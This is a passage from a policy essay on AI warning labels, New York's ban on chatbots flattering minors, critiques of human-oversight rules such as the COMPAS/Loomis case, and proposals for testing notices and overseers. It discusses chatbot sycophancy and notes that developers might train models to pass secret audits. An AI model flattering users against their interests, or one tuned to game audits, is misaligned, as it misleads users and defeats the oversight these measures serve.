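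Plain AI labels had no detectable benefit in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study or in Ibrahim and colleagues'. Both studies used short conversations, and neither measured emotional attachment or interrupted a long session. They are good evidence that these notices won't protect users from bad advice, but only weak evidence about whether an interruption can slow the growth of an attachment. The timing of the notices is a more obvious problem, because someone who talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening sees only the opening notice and has probably stopped reading it by the second month.

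In December 2025, a large group of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter did not have the force of law. They asked for safeguards that included independent audits and notices to users who had been exposed to potentially harmful outputs, like the notices companies send customers after a data breach. Customers can change their passwords after a breach, but it is less clear what users can do about a belief the AI has influenced. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people right after writing that the autocomplete tool was biased, the warning did not reverse the tool's effect on their opinions.

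### New York's ban on flattering minors

New York has since passed a law that requires more than notices. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators will have to check users' ages and block a list of "unsafe" features for anyone under 18. A chatbot may not present itself to a minor as human, claim a personal relationship with them, bring up personal information from an earlier session or encourage them to keep secrets. The version of the bill that the New York State Senate published also prohibits outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user".

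The law avoids the weaknesses of a warning because the teenager doesn't have to notice, believe or apply anything. But it works only if companies and courts can recognise sycophancy. The first version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covered only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, objected that this is difficult to determine objectively. The final wording drops the comparison with safety, which leaves one less thing to prove but makes the ban much wider. For example, a company may break the law if its chatbot replies "Lovely start!" to a 15-year-old's clumsy poem.

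The experts in Ye and colleagues' survey would probably agree that unwarranted praise is sycophantic, but they were divided over softened criticism, which many teachers would offer a 15-year-old. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum similarly asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the industry group Tech:NYC, which called the language vague and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn.

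The penalties give companies a reason to be cautious. The state attorney general can sue a company for damages, and a court could shut down the chatbot and order the company to destroy data. A company could respond by making its chatbot firmer with everyone, but that carries a risk. Several of the models that Ma and colleagues trained to resist pressure became worse at accepting good evidence from users.

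The ban also fails to cover most people in the cases where oversight matters most. It protects only minors, and it excludes certain tools for customer service, research, technical assistance and internal business use. It does not limit how often a hospital's diagnostic assistant agrees with the doctors who use it.

A California law signed in September 2026 instead requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News. The law doesn't have to define every bad output in advance, but its value depends on what the auditors measure. An audit will add little if they check only that a company has displayed its warnings.

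### Ben Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise bad systems. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, the official gets the blame instead of the people who chose the tool.

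Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, describes a milder form of the second problem in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and think they needn't worry about an AI once a person is overseeing it.

*Loomis* fits Green's argument well. Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS for its own population, the court knew of studies that questioned the program's accuracy and fairness, and the defendant could not examine its method. The court still allowed judges to use it, partly because it expected written cautions to help them give the scores the right weight. If the cautions don't do that, the court relied in part on a safeguard that doesn't work.

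Green would move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, his proposal would require the institution to justify and evaluate the system, and a democratic body would then review and approve it. The justification would include evidence that the planned human oversight works. Under such a rule, Wisconsin would have had to validate COMPAS and test the cautions on judges before using either.

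One reply to Green is that imperfect oversight can still prevent a lot of harm. Clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the computer's false readings of atrial fibrillation, and patients would have been worse off if those readings had gone straight into their treatment. Green can accept this, since he doesn't propose removing people from decisions. He objects to treating their presence as proof of safety, and the evidence on automation bias supports him.

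Another reply is that human oversight can be better organised. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and borrows remedies from democratic institutions, such as fixed terms, collective decisions, a duty to give reasons and review by others. These remedies also need testing, especially collective decisions, which did not help the pilots.

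Institutions can also fail at oversight. Some of the hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model presumably had committees that approved it. An independent measurement of the model's error rate exposed its faults, and a review without such a measurement might have given it the kind of false legitimacy that worries Green.

His claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about human performance, because it depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. If the court in *Loomis* would otherwise have banned COMPAS from sentencing, the cautions helped legitimize a questionable tool, but if it would have let judges use the scores without cautions, adding them may have been a small improvement.

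### Other reasons to disclose

A notice may be useful even if it doesn't correct anyone's judgement. A patient who learns that an AI helped to read her scan can ask for a second human reading. A hospital that learns how often a product misses small tumours can buy a different one. Article 26 also requires deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. A job applicant who doesn't know that software screened her application cannot challenge the result.

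A notice may need to lower people's trust when they are deciding whether to use a system at all. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, for example, sycophancy labels made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. Such a label might be more useful in an app store, where people would see it before starting a conversation, than above the chat.

Consent is only meaningful if people can refuse. A patient may have no other hospital to go to, and a defendant in Wisconsin could not decline to have a COMPAS score in his file. But he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, including how many times he had been arrested, and correct any errors. This disclosure helped because he knew those facts better than anyone else in the courtroom.

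Disclosure can also make it easier to hold someone responsible, although not always the right person. If a developer has told a hospital in writing that its product underestimates risk in one group of patients, the hospital cannot later claim ignorance. But a developer can also use the line "AI can make mistakes" to blame a radiologist who had no say in buying the product and may have no time to check it. A law that requires a notice should specify the notice's purpose, since a notice meant to inform a buyer needs different content and timing from one meant to change a diagnosis.

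### Writing better rules

If a notice is meant to help people correct for bias, the law should require it to state the direction and size of any known bias. After reading "This system misses 20% of tumours smaller than 6 mm and 5% of larger ones" (the figures are invented), a radiologist would know to look again for small tumours when the result is negative. In the earlier calculation, knowing the direction brought most of the benefit. Chiang and Yin's participants, after reading where an AI performed worse, also relied on it less when it was wrong. But no one has tested whether such a notice would work for professionals who see it every day, and Cain's small unpublished experiment found no benefit from giving a direction.

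The main burden is testing the system on enough patients of each kind, which the developer has to repeat after every update because a notice about a bias that no longer exists can do as much harm as an undisclosed bias. The court in *Loomis* foresaw part of this problem and wanted its cautions revised as evidence came in. An expiry date on each notice would be a stricter version of the same idea. Publishing the figures could also be worthwhile if hospitals used them to choose between products, even if no radiologist changed a reading.

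Regulators should also test how notices affect decisions. A survey can confirm that doctors understand a warning and find it helpful, but that doesn't show that the warning works. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study remembered the AI label that failed. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to see the notice or not, give them a mixture of right and wrong advice, and count how often they accept each.

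A test of the notice would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%. To check that the notice doesn't also reduce the acceptance of right advice, it would need about 900 decisions on right advice in each group, enough to detect a fall from 85% to 80%. At two minutes a case, all these decisions would take less than 90 hours of doctors' time. A real test would need more, since decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, but a regulator could run one test of a standard notice instead of requiring every company to run its own. In a similar experiment, judges could read the same case file with a high or a low COMPAS score, with or without the *Loomis* cautions. The cautions work if they reduce the effect of the score on the sentence.

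The AI Act's requirement of effective oversight would be stronger if deployers had to measure how often their overseers catch errors. They could do this by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation among the real ones. Airports already test screeners similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

Planting errors in scans can assess a radiology department fairly quickly, but not an individual radiologist. A hospital needs about 96 planted errors to estimate the share that its radiologists catch to within 10 percentage points. If it plants one error in every 200 scans, a department that reads 500 scans a day would reach that number in about two months, but one radiologist reading 50 a day would need more than a year and a half.

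A planted error could be disastrous if it reached a patient, so someone has to remove it before the report goes out. Staff may also resent the tests, particularly if managers use the results to discipline them. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, which the hospital may not know. A trial would be needed to find out whether regular testing also makes radiologists more alert, or only more suspicious of correct advice, and the hospital would need to record how often they reject correct recommendations too.

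Laws that regulate the system's behaviour require the least of users. A rule against sycophancy would be easier to enforce if it specified a measurement. An auditor could describe a quarrel between two sisters to a chatbot twice, once from each sister's point of view, and count how often it sides with the speaker. A second measurement would have to check that the chatbot still changes its answer when a user presents good evidence, or companies could pass the first by making a chatbot that never changes its answers. Auditors would need to keep their test questions secret and replace them regularly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Even a good score wouldn't show whether people who use the chatbot make better decisions.

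Researchers could use New York's ban to study what such a duty achieves. From January 2027, they could compare teenagers in New York with those in similar states, looking at how the teenagers use chatbots and what they come to believe about their own disputes. Researchers would need to collect the first data before the law takes effect, and the comparison would fail if companies, for simplicity, changed their chatbots nationwide.
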